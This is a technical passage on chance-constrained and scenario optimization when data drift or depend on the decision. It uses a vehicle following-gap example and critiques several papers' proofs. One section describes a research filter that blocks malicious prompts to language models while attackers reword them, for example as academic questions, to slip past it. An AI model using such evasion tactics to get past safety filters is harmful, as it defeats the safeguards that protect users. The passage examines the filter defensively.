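Suppose an engineer has recorded 10,000 dry and wet runs, 9,000 before the rainy season and 1,000 since it began. Rain doubles the gap needed in any run. The engineer picks the shortest gap that fails in at most 1% of the recorded runs. With the distributions from earlier, that gap is about 55 metres, and it fails in 6.4% of runs in the rainy season. Using only the 1,000 newer runs would have given a gap of about 92 metres and a failure rate near 1%.

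A gap that covers every recorded run is safer, because old runs can only lengthen it. But the engineer may still rely too much on those runs. The largest gap needed in a million dry runs averages 144 metres, and the ordinary formula limits its violation probability V to 0.00046% with 99% confidence. In the rain, that gap fails in about 0.075% of runs, 160 times the certified limit. If conditions improve instead, the old runs keep the gap longer than necessary.

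### A budget for change

In *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022) keep the assumption that scenarios are independent but let each one come from a different distribution. They assume that the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of any two scenarios k steps apart is at most ρ(k), a function called the variation budget, which the engineer knows in advance.

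The shape of this function depends on the kind of change:

- If the needed gaps drift by at most 0.01 millimetres per run, ρ(k) is 0.01·k millimetres. At 100 runs a day, this allows up to 37 centimetres a year.
- If an update may shift them by 2 centimetres at any moment, but at most once in 10,000 runs, ρ(k) is already 2 centimetres at k = 1. The budget has to allow for an update since the last recorded run. An engineer who knows the release date can do better by dropping every run from before it.
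- If the seasons lengthen every needed gap by 5 metres in midwinter and shorten it by 5 metres in midsummer, the distance between two dates k days apart is at most 10·|sin(πk/365)| metres. That is 10 metres after half a year, 9 centimetres after a day and zero after a year, so last year's runs from the same date are more useful than yesterday's.

Yan and colleagues enforce the requirement on a ball around each scenario, and the radius r may depend on the scenario's age. By the r/s rule, applied to each scenario separately, a design that violates its requirement on the next run with probability above ε must fail somewhere in the ball around a scenario of age k with probability at least

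p_k = max(0, ε − ρ(k)/r_k)

Now suppose there are m candidate designs, and the engineer accepts any that fails on at most a share α of the N balls. The theorem states that the probability of accepting a design with V above ε on the next run is at most

m × P(at most αN of N independent events occur)

where the event for the scenario of age k has probability p_k. If the design has to pass every ball, α is zero and the second factor is the product of the terms 1 − p_k. The guarantee covers all accepted designs at once, so the engineer may choose among them after seeing the data.

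For a continuous range of designs, Yan and colleagues tighten the requirement by an amount γ and replace m with (LD/γ + 1)ⁿ. Here n is the number of design variables, D the width of their range, and L the fastest rate at which the requirement changes with the design.

They suggest making each radius proportional to ρ(k), so that older scenarios get larger balls. In the following-gap example, with a drift of 0.01 millimetres per run, the engineer could add 2 millimetres to each recorded gap for every run of age. Every ρ(k)/r_k is then 0.5%, and 919 runs certify a V of at most 1% with 99% confidence. The newest run gets a margin of 2 millimetres and the oldest 1.84 metres. (The factor m is unnecessary for a single gap, because a run that rules out one gap also rules out every shorter one.)

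The paper also offers a convenient sample-size formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but for the same case it requires about 92,000 runs, a hundred times as many. Drift adds a further problem, since the oldest of those runs would need a margin of 184 metres.

If α is above zero, the solver can drop some scenarios. Yan and colleagues expect it to drop mostly old ones, because the large balls around old scenarios restrict the design most. Dropping stale data would be useful, but allowing it makes the problem non-convex.

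### Scenario programs under drift

Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, avoid that difficulty by requiring a design to pass every ball and certifying only the optimal design. In their simpler model, any two of the distributions are at most ρ apart, however much time separates them. In a more detailed model, each pair has its own limit on that distance.

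For a convex program with d variables and the same radius r around every scenario, their argument gives

P(V > ε) ≤ C(N,d) · (1 − ε + ρ/r)^(N−d)

This is the simple union bound mentioned with Pick-to-Learn, except that a bad design now passes each of the other N − d scenarios with probability at most 1 − ε + ρ/r instead of 1 − ε.

The printed theorem has N+1−d in the exponent, but the proof supports only N−d. Its final exponential form is also missing a factor in front of ε, so it exceeds 1 for any realistic N. The paper's first lemma is false because it omits the ball around the scenario. With the ball included, as in the lemma of Yan and colleagues, the bound above follows.

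Without drift, this bound reduces to an older scenario bound rather than the exact one. With ρ/r at 0.5% and both limits at 1%, it requires about 2,480 runs for the fixed gap, compared with 919 from the direct calculation.

For non-convex problems, Shukla and colleagues count afterwards how many scenarios determine the solution. If k of the N scenarios are enough to reproduce the solution, then with confidence 1−β its violation probability is at most

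ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N·C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)) + ρ/r

For example, with 1,000 scenarios, k = 5 and β = 1%, the limit is 4.1% without drift and 5.1% when ρ/r = 1%.

Their first experiment looks for the shortest interval that covers a random quantity, using 309 scenarios and an ε of 10%. The ordinary scenario program gives a half-width of 3.25. If nothing drifts, the confidence parameter, which bounds the chance of a misleading sample, is 0.0001. Under drift, adding a margin of 1.8 increases the half-width to 5.05 and gives a confidence parameter of 0.17. Raising the margin by a third, to 2.4, increases the half-width to 5.65 and reduces the confidence parameter by a factor of about 60, to 0.0028.

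The second experiment steers an uncertain linear system towards the origin in eight steps, using only whole-number inputs from −5 to 5. With 1,000 scenarios, the limit ε(k) falls as ρ/r falls, and it matches the known result for a fixed distribution when ρ/r reaches zero. Both experiments evaluate the formulas, but their results don't include how often the designs failed on drifting data, so we can't tell how far the guaranteed limits are above the actual failure rates.

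### The best window for the following gap

An engineer who uses the same margin for every run has to decide how many past runs to include. Suppose the distribution drifts by at most ρ per run, and let the gap θ be the largest gap needed in the last N runs, plus a margin s. Let q be the value that the gap needed in the next run exceeds with probability ε.

1. V exceeds ε exactly when θ is smaller than q, which means that all N recorded runs needed less than q − s.
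2. By the r/s rule, a recorded run of age k needed less than q − s with probability at most 1 − ε + kρ/s.
3. The runs are independent, so the probability that all N needed less than q − s is at most the product of 1 − ε + kρ/s over k = 1 to N. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), and the ages add up to N(N+1)/2, this product is at most exp(−Nε + ρN(N+1)/(2s)).
4. Setting this equal to β and solving for ε gives, with confidence 1−β,

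V ≤ ln(1/β)/N + ρ(N+1)/(2s)

The first term falls as the window grows, because there is more evidence. The second rises, because the evidence gets older on average. With β at 1%, a margin of 1 metre and a drift of 0.01 millimetres per run, the limits are:

| Runs in the window | Sampling term | Drift term | Limit on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61% | 0.05% | 4.66% |
| 459 | 1.00% | 0.23% | 1.23% |
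| 960 | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.96% |
| 2,000 | 0.23% | 1.00% | 1.23% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.00% | 5.05% |

The best window is √(2s·ln(1/β)/ρ), or about 960 runs, and no window certifies a V much below 1%. At that length, the drift term for the oldest run, kρ/s, equals ε, so that run no longer counts as evidence. The theorem of Yan and colleagues gives any older runs zero weight rather than negative weight, so its limit stays at 0.96% for longer windows instead of rising. The extra runs can still lengthen the gap.

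The lowest limit is about √(2ρ·ln(1/β)/s), so halving it takes four times the margin. To reach 0.1% instead of 1%, the engineer would have to add about 92 metres.

Collecting data faster is an easier way to lower the limit, because roads and brakes drift with time, not with the number of runs. If ten times as many vehicles record runs, the drift per run falls to a tenth. The best window is then about 3,000 runs, which the larger fleet collects in about a third of the time. With that window, the limit falls to 0.3%. However, runs recorded over the same few days share weather, so they may no longer be independent.

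The limit also applies only to the next run. If a gap stays in use, each further run raises the limit by ρ/s, which is one percentage point per 1,000 runs here. At 100 runs a day, a limit of 0.96% becomes almost 2% after ten days, so the guarantee is useful only for a limited time. An engineer who renews it regularly also has to divide β among the renewals to keep the same confidence that they all hold.

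As with any Wasserstein bound, much of this caution covers changes concentrated in a few runs. If the engineer knew that drift lengthened every needed gap by the same 0.01 millimetres, a window of 459 runs and a margin of 5 millimetres would be enough for the 1% limit.

### Where the drift rate comes from

Yan and colleagues assume ρ(k) is known, and Shukla and colleagues also assume a known limit. Recorded data can provide only part of that limit. On dry roads, the difference between the average needed gaps in two blocks of 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 45 centimetres. A drift of 0.01 millimetres per run takes 100,000 runs to reach 1 metre, roughly twice that error. The engineer can therefore detect such a drift only over a period a hundred times longer than the window that the drift is supposed to determine.

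Even a precise measurement would not show how quickly the change happened. A metre of drift over 100,000 runs could have accumulated evenly or all in one afternoon, and the two cases require very different budgets. The average could also stay stable while the number of emergency stops grows.

Past data can bound future drift only if the future changes no faster than the past did. That assumption is reasonable when a physical process limits the rate of change. For example, a manufacturer can measure how quickly brake pads wear under the harshest use and require a replacement before the wear exceeds the budget. Nothing comparable limits how quickly a new kind of vehicle appears on the road or a city changes its traffic rules. For those changes, the engineer has to choose ρ by judgement and, as with M, can report the limit on V for several values of ρ.

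Berger and Jungers tried a method without a drift budget on a path-planning problem in which an obstacle moves back and forth. Their algorithm learns the sample size from earlier rounds, weighting each in proportion to its time step so that newer rounds count more. The planned paths met the risk limit at least as often as intended, but the proofs do not cover changing distributions. Older rounds also lose influence slowly, and after ten full cycles the latest cycle has only 19% of the weight. This does little harm when the obstacle keeps returning, but the algorithm would adapt too slowly to a permanent change.

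### Correcting the gap after every run

Online methods control the average over many runs instead of making a claim about the next run. Adaptive conformal inference, a well-known example, builds on conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys for autonomous systems. For a single gap, standard conformal prediction amounts to the earlier rule of dropping a fixed number of the largest needed gaps. That rule relies on exchangeable data, and the data are not exchangeable when the environment drifts.

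The adaptive version keeps a working risk level a and corrects it after each run:

new a = a + η·(ε − e)

Here e is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it passed, and η is a step size. The vehicle uses the gap that a fraction a of recent runs exceeded. A failure therefore lowers a and lengthens the gap, while each success shortens it slightly. If a falls to zero or below, the method requires an unlimited gap, so in practice the vehicle stays parked until a is above zero again.

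The guarantee comes from adding up the corrections. After T runs, a has changed by η times the difference between εT and the number of failures. Since a can never fall below −η, the number of failures can exceed εT by at most a₁/η + 1, where a₁ is the starting value of a. If ε and a₁ are 1% and η is 0.5%, at most 1,003 of 100,000 runs can fail. This bound holds for any sequence of runs, even if the environment changes abruptly, and does not require the runs to be independent or ρ to be known.

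A guarantee on the long-run average failure rate doesn't protect any particular run. A vehicle that kept no gap on every hundredth run and stayed parked for the other 99 would also have an average failure rate of 1%. More realistically, the method might let the gap shrink all summer and then fail repeatedly in the first week of ice. The long-run average would still be correct, because those failures would cause the method to widen the gap again.

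A limit on the average over many runs is acceptable when a failure means a wrong forecast that does little harm. It is more useful if the engineer sets a stricter requirement than avoiding a crash, such as keeping 10 metres to spare, so that the method learns from near misses. For a passenger on an icy morning, a limit on the average over 100,000 runs is a poor substitute for a limit on V.

### Withdrawing the guarantee when something changes

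A monitor leaves the original guarantee in place until the data show that it no longer applies. How well this works depends on how quickly the monitor detects the change.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for software that sorts written requests by what the user wants. The software answers only when its confidence is high enough, with a certificate that at least 90% of its answers are correct. To simulate a change, the researchers turned a small share of confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Their monitor tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints and obtained correct labels for 5% of the traffic. With a shift of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

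Labelling 5% of 2,000 requests gives 100 labels, and a shift of 2.5 percentage points adds two or three errors among them. Because the monitor tests repeatedly, it also has to divide its false-alarm allowance among all its checks. A result for text classification doesn't give a detection rate for vehicles, but the same shortage of evidence would affect vehicles too, especially since that shift is larger than the 1% limit in the gap example.

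Suppose a gap normally fails in 0.5% of runs, and the engineer checks the failure count once after 1,000 runs, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The alarm threshold must then be at least 12 failures. If V has risen to 1%, the check detects the change about 30% of the time. If V has risen to 2%, it detects the change 98% of the time, but by then about 20 runs have failed.

A monitor can detect a change much faster if it uses the needed gap from every run instead of only counting failures. If rain doubles all needed gaps, the average of 30 runs reveals the change 94% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate. But this works only for changes that affect ordinary runs. If only emergency stops become harder, the average hardly changes.

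After an alarm, the engineer still needs a new guarantee. In the experiments of Priye and colleagues, the difficulty of restoring one depended on what had changed. When the share of requests outside the software's remit rose to 30%, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting can't correct for a change that makes the same requests produce more errors, because the inputs look the same as before. When a shift of this kind was 5%, new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of requests answered. At 10%, no repetition of the experiment produced a certificate.

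After an abrupt change, a vehicle needs at least 459 new runs to certify its gap at 1% again, which takes almost five days at 100 runs a day. Until then it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the old data, such as a much longer gap, a lower speed or staying parked.

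## When the controller changes the distribution it meets

Other drivers may move into a long following gap, so an engineer who changes the gap may also change the traffic. Uncertainty that the controller affects in this way is called decision-dependent, or endogenous. Changes that the controller does not cause, such as winter or worn tyres, are exogenous. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, similarly separate distributions that change with time from those that depend on the decision. The scenario theorem needs exogenous uncertainty because it assumes the same distribution P for every candidate design.

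### Disturbances that can be replayed

Feedback alone does not invalidate the guarantee. Suppose each scenario is a recording of the road friction and the speed of the car ahead at every moment. The engineer can replay it against any candidate controller by simulating how the vehicle would have moved. The vehicle's own speed and position depend on the controller, but the 459 recordings and their distribution stay the same. Whether a controller fails on a recording then depends only on the controller and the recording, so the theorem applies however complicated the feedback is.

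For example, a recording might show the car ahead braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s and stopping in 75 metres. A following vehicle at the same speed that reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² travels 120 metres, so it needs a gap of 45 metres. One that reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs only 15 metres. The engineer can calculate both gaps from the recording, but can't calculate the second from a log that contains only the first.

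Replay therefore requires a log of causes rather than results, and an accurate model of the vehicle. It also assumes that the car ahead would have braked the same way whatever the vehicle behind it did. This assumption is reasonable for an emergency stop but poor for a driver deciding whether to merge.

### States logged under an older controller

A vehicle's states depend partly on its controller, so they are not external disturbances. Suppose the engineer checks a new braking rule on 459 logged moments from separate trips, all driven by an older controller that kept a gap of at least 50 metres. If the new rule keeps a gap of 30 metres, the vehicle will spend most of its time in states that the log doesn't contain. The guarantee covers only moments that the old controller would produce.

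The same problem affects imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound, because the learned controller influences the states it meets next. Their bound on how much worse it performs than the expert grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a learned driver makes an error in 0.1% of the expert's states, and a trip has 200 steps. If errors had no effect on later states, the driver would make 0.2 errors per trip on average. If the first error instead leads to unfamiliar states, where the driver gets every remaining step wrong, the average is about 19.

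Ross and Bagnell propose moving slowly from the expert's policy, or rule for choosing actions, to the learned one over several rounds of training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduces DAgger, which retrains the learner on states that the learner itself visits, with the expert supplying the right actions. The learner's errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

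How badly errors compound depends on the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as more benign when states and actions are discrete. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps for broad classes of learning algorithms, even when the demonstrations are infinitely long. A one-millimetre deviation that grew by 5% per step would reach 17 metres after 200 steps.

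A scenario guarantee avoids the problem if each scenario is a whole run under the new controller, because compounding errors will then appear in the test. Such runs are hard to get before the new controller is in use.

### Reweighting old runs

If the old controller chose its actions partly at random, its runs can provide evidence about a new one. The probability of a run is a product of the controller's choices and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both controllers, so they cancel in the ratio:

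weight of a run = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a controller chooses action a in state s. Averaging the weighted failures over the old runs gives an unbiased estimate of the new controller's failure rate, as in importance sampling.

The weights multiply at each step, so they can grow quickly. If no action is more than 1.1 times as probable under the new controller as under the old one, a run of 50 steps can be 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as probable. With a density-ratio bound M of 117, certifying a 1% limit with 99% confidence takes about 54,000 runs from the old controller instead of 459. To keep M at 4 over 50 steps, the ratio at each step must stay below 1.028.

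Reweighting weakens an estimate of the failure rate much less than it weakens a guarantee. Suppose the old controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. If failures are unrelated to the weights, reweighting 50-step runs reduces the estimate's precision about as much as discarding 39% of them. The guarantee weakens much more because it must hold even if every failure occurs in runs with a weight near 117.

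Many controllers have no usable weights. A vehicle that always keeps a 30-metre gap never does what one that always keeps a 46-metre gap would do, so reweighting the first vehicle's runs cannot make them represent the second's.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that choosing among many candidates on the same old data brings back the problem of a reused test set. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and caps the ratio between new and old action probabilities. Raising the cap lets the agent move from the safe policy towards an optimised one, and calibration on the safe policy's data determines how high the cap can go. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the agent wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. The guarantee limits the expected loss, which is an average,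 so it is not a two-layer statement.

Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment is stationary. Drivers who react only to what they see in the current run don't violate this assumption. A driver who cuts into a 46-metre gap would have done the same if the old controller had left one, so the reaction cancels like any other response. The cancellation fails if drivers learn over several months that a certain make of vehicle always gives way, because the same action then leads to a different response.

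### Drivers who cut into the gap

Suppose that nobody cuts into a 30-metre gap, and each further metre raises the share of runs with a cut-in by one percentage point. A car that cuts in halves the gap, so that run needs twice the gap it would otherwise need. Without cut-ins, the needed gaps follow the earlier dry-road distribution.

The old controller keeps 30 metres. The engineer has so many of its runs that sampling error is negligible, and calculates that a 46-metre gap will fail in 1% of runs. But with 46 metres in use, 16% of runs have a cut-in, and the gap fails in 2.4% of runs. The engineer collects new data, redesigns the gap and repeats the process:

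| Gap in use during recording | New gap, designed to fail in 1% of runs | Failure rate once in use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 46 m | 2.4% |
| 46 m | 60 m | 1.7% |
| 60 m | 69 m | 1.3% |
| 69 m | 74 m | 1.1% |

The gap eventually settles at about 78 metres, with cut-ins in 48% of runs. Until then, every new gap exceeds the limit. Collecting more data in each round would not help, because the new gap changes the traffic that the data describe.

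### Limiting each change

An engineer can still use the old runs if the new controller is close enough to the old one. Let V_old(θ) be the violation probability of a gap θ in the traffic that the old gap produces, and V_new(θ) the same probability in the traffic that the new gap produces. If a one-metre change in the gap changes the probability of any event by at most L, then

V_new(θ_new) ≤ V_old(θ_new) + L·|θ_new − θ_old|

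This is the total variation rule, with the shift bounded by L times the size of the change. In the cut-in example, L is 0.25 percentage points per metre. A two-metre change adds 0.5 percentage points, which is half of the 1% limit, and 919 old runs are enough to certify the other half. The jump from 30 to 46 metres adds 4 percentage points, so the bound is 5%, while the true rate is 2.4%.

A similar bound holds for controllers that choose actions randomly. If the old and new controllers' action probabilities differ by at most η in total variation distance in every state, the probability of a failure within T steps rises by at most Tη. Over 50 steps, an η of 0.01% adds at most half a percentage point. The general idea is to bound a new policy's risk by the old policy's risk plus a penalty for the difference between them. Prinster and colleagues trace this idea to work by Kakade and Langford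 in 2002.

Small steps don't help an engineer much when the current controller is far from meeting the limit. The 30-metre gap fails in 5% of runs, so lengthening it two metres at a time would mean deploying one unsafe gap after another. It is better to start from a gap that is certainly long enough and shorten it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, take this approach to thresholds for predictions that influence the outcome, such as a bank's estimates of who will default on a loan. They start from a threshold that causes no loss. After each deployment, they draw fresh data and accept a less cautious threshold only if

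average loss in the data + allowance for sampling error + τ × (size of the change) ≤ limit

where τ is an upper limit on how strongly the threshold affects the distribution. For a gap with a 1% limit and a τ of 0.1 percentage points per metre, the engineer could shorten the gap by 4 metres if the first two terms came to at most 0.6% at the shorter gap. The confidence is divided among the rounds, so with high probability every threshold along the way is safe. The procedure stops when further progress would be too small. As with M, the user has to supply τ from knowledge of the problem, and the guarantee fails if τ is too low.

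### Performative scenario optimization

In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Quanyan Zhu and Zhengye Han make the distribution depend on the decision within the scenario program itself. Let V_x(y) be the violation probability of a decision y under the distribution that decision x produces. A performative solution x* is the cheapest of all decisions y that satisfy

V_x*(y) ≤ ε

The decision must therefore be optimal under the distribution that it produces itself. In the cut-in example, the solution is the 78-metre gap. To find such a point without a model of how people respond, Zhu and Han alternate between sampling and optimising:

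1. Put the current decision into use and draw N scenarios from the distribution it produces.
2. Find the cheapest decision that meets the requirement in all N scenarios.
3. Put that decision into use and repeat, with N growing slowly.

Whether the rounds settle depends on how strongly the best decision reacts to the current one. Let φ(x) be the exact solution at risk level ε under the distribution that x produces. The contraction condition is

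distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) ≤ K × distance between x and x′, with K < 1

There is then exactly one performative solution, and each exact round multiplies the distance to it by at most K. In the cut-in example, K is 0.9 at a gap of 30 metres and about 0.4 near 78 metres. If every extra metre of gap required another 1.1 metres, the gap would grow without end.

#### Problems in the proofs

Zhu and Han also claim that a solution exists even without the contraction condition, citing Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. That theorem requires the set of best responses to each decision to be convex, so that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Their proof doesn't show that the set is convex, and chance constraints don't ensure it, even when the requirement in each scenario is convex.

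For example, suppose a vehicle should drive as near the centre of a wide lane as possible. In 1% of runs, a hazard on the left requires it to be at least a metre to the right of the centre. In another 1%, a hazard on the right requires it to be at least a metre to the left. If the vehicle may fail in at most 1% of runs, it can drive a metre or more to either side of the centre, but not in between, where it would fail in 2% of runs.

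Now suppose hazards become slightly more common on whichever side the vehicle uses, and slightly rarer on the other. If it keeps right, hazards on the right exceed 1% and the best response is to keep left. If it keeps left, the best response is to keep right, and if it drives in the middle, the best responses are the two sides. No position is a best response to itself, so the existence theorem is false as stated. (Letting the required distance vary slightly from run to run satisfies the theorem's other conditions.)

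A solution exists if every decision has a single best response that changes continuously with the decision. Zhu and Han later assume that the best response is unique and try to prove that its rate of change is bounded. However, their argument relies on results for convex programs, and it bounds the square of the distance between two responses, which is not enough to bound the distance in proportion to the change in the decision. The contraction condition therefore has to be assumed or checked in each application.

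The convergence proof for the sampled version assumes that the decision covering all N scenarios approaches the exact solution at risk level ε as N grows. But on dry roads, the gap that covers every run keeps growing with N and moves further from the 46 metres that a 1% limit requires. In general, covering every sample leads towards the worst-case design of robust optimization. The engineer could allow a fixed share of violations slightly below ε, but the optimization problem would then no longer be convex. Keeping N fixed would preserve convexity, but the gap would keep varying randomly from round to round.

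The scenario bound in each round also applies to the new decision under the old decision's distribution. It limits V_old(θ_new), but the risk on the road is V_new(θ_new). The two are equal at a performative solution, but in the cut-in example, V_new(θ_new) exceeded the limit in every round before the solution was reached.

#### A filter for malicious prompts

Zhu and Han apply their method to a guardrail for large language models, a fast filter that blocks prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The filter is a linear classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. When it blocks an openly malicious prompt, attackers rewrite the request, for example as an academic question. The filter then learns from the rewritten prompts, and the cycle repeats.

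In the experiment, the malicious prompts moved in the embedding space, and the filter's weights approached a fixed point as the sample size grew. The results are plots of the filter's boundary, its weights and the sample sizes. They don't include the share of malicious prompts that got through, so they are evidence that the filter converges but don't show whether it is safe.

The attacker model also appears to have the wrong sign. A malicious prompt counts as blocked with the required margin if its score is −1 or lower, so an attacker should try to raise the score, but the printed formula lowers it. If the attacker can change the score by 1, the formula moves a prompt from −0.5 to −1.5, where the filter blocks it easily, instead of to +0.5. If the simulation used this formula, the filter was adapting to attackers who made their prompts easier to detect.

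### Stable decisions and the best decision

A decision is stable if retraining on the data it produces leads to the same decision. The best decision has the lowest cost among those that meet the limit under the conditions they themselves produce. In the cut-in example, the 78-metre gap is both stable and best, but in other cases the stable decision and the best one can differ.

Suppose cut-ins occur in half of all runs when the gap is longer than 50 metres, and in none otherwise. A manufacturer that starts with a 30-metre gap will settle at 46 metres, while one that starts at 60 will settle at 79 because its data always contain cut-ins. Both final gaps are stable, and the second manufacturer cannot tell from its data that a 46-metre gap would work.

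The best gap may not be stable under retraining. Suppose gaps shorter than 50 metres make merging drivers brake suddenly, which doubles the gap needed in every run. Data recorded with a long gap suggest that 46 metres is enough. In use, that gap fails in 10% of runs, and retraining on the new data raises it to 92 metres. With 92 metres in use, 46 looks sufficient again, so retraining alternates between the two forever. A 50-metre gap would fail in only 0.7% of runs, but retraining on its data would shorten it.

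To find the best decision, the engineer has to know how people would respond to decisions that are not in use. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a political party that adjusts its positions to opinion polls, while those positions also shift public opinion. Repeatedly polling and adjusting can be suboptimal because it ignores this influence. The paper's algorithm corrects for how sensitive the long-run distribution is to the decision, and this sensitivity can be learned from data under suitable conditions. An engineer could estimate it by trying different gaps in comparable cities.

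*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds ambiguity sets to this problem, since the distribution that each decision produces is itself uncertain. Each round minimises the worst expected loss over a set centred on the distribution that the previous decision produced. Under the paper's conditions, the decisions converge to a robust stable decision, and the paper bounds how much worse this decision can be than the robust optimal one.

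### Planning among people who react

Pedestrians may respond to a car's movements while the car is planning around theirs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) separates a pedestrian's intentions, which don't depend on the car, from the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Engineers usually have neither a record of the intentions nor the rule for the reactions. If they had both, they could replay them against any plan.

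The method therefore predicts each pedestrian's path and keeps the car outside a safety radius around it. Suppose the current radius is r, and the latest runs show that a radius of q would have been enough. A smaller radius changes the car's route, which may change the pedestrian's behaviour. The new radius r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

where κ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.3, the smallest safe choice is about 1.23 metres. This calculation needs κ to be below 1, and the proof that the radius converges needs κ to be below one third.

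Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated one car and one pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round, and aimed for the predicted region to contain the pedestrian in 90% of runs. The region's radius shrank to about 0.78, and the region met the target in every round. When they left out the term for the pedestrian's reaction, the share of runs in which the region contained the pedestrian fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing.

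In a second simulation, a small drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, although κ was 0.6 and the convergence proof did not apply. Even the uncorrected methods caused no collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. The simulation therefore shows that the method reduces unnecessary caution, but not whether it protects against collisions.

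The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that small changes in the car's plan cause only small changes in the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian at the kerb decides either to cross or to wait, and a slightly slower car may change that decision. The pedestrian's position a few seconds later could then differ by the width of the road.

A controller can cause a similar shift even when no other people are involved. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that allow for the error of a learned model. In one example, the model gets the direction of the control's effect backwards. The old controller is always safe, and the engineer measures the model's error in its runs. To allow for that error, the new controller pushes harder in the direction the model predicts is safe, which drives the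 system out of the safe region from almost every starting point. The measured error was accurate for the old controller, but the error grows with the strength of the command, so it is larger under the new one.

They again add an allowance for how much the error can grow when the controller changes. Under the general formula, this allowance grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be much larger than necessary for long tasks. An engineer can estimate a smaller value from data, but the chance that this estimate is too low reduces the overall confidence.

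### Fresh tests after each redeployment

The simplest remedy is to test the new controller in the conditions it produces. For a gap already in use, 459 fresh, independent runs without a failure again support the 1% limit, this time for the traffic that gap produces. The test requires no values for L, τ or κ, and no proof that the rounds will converge. As with any repeated test, each redeployment needs its own share of β.

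The first of these runs take place before there is any guarantee, so they need other protection, such as a safety driver or a test track where a collision does little harm. If the new gap fails in 5% of runs, 459 runs would contain about 23 failures, although an engineer who stops at the first failure needs only 20 runs on average. Since deployments can cost much more than samples, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao adapt several standard algorithms so that the number of deployments grows only logarithmically. This speeds up the search for a stable decision but doesn't certify that the decision is safe.

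Drivers may also take time to respond. Suppose the 78-metre gap leads to cut-ins in 24% of runs during the first month but 48% eventually. The gap then fails in about 0.5% of runs during that month and in 1% later. This is a basic difficulty, according to He and colleagues, because the engineer wants to know about the long-run distribution but can only sample from the current one.

The number of vehicles matters too. Ten test vehicles will hardly change how people in a city drive, but with 100,000 on the road, other drivers might learn that these vehicles always leave room. A manufacturer can release the new gap in stages and repeat the test at each stage, after giving drivers time to adjust. The last stage still has to include enough vehicles to produce the traffic that the whole fleet will meet.
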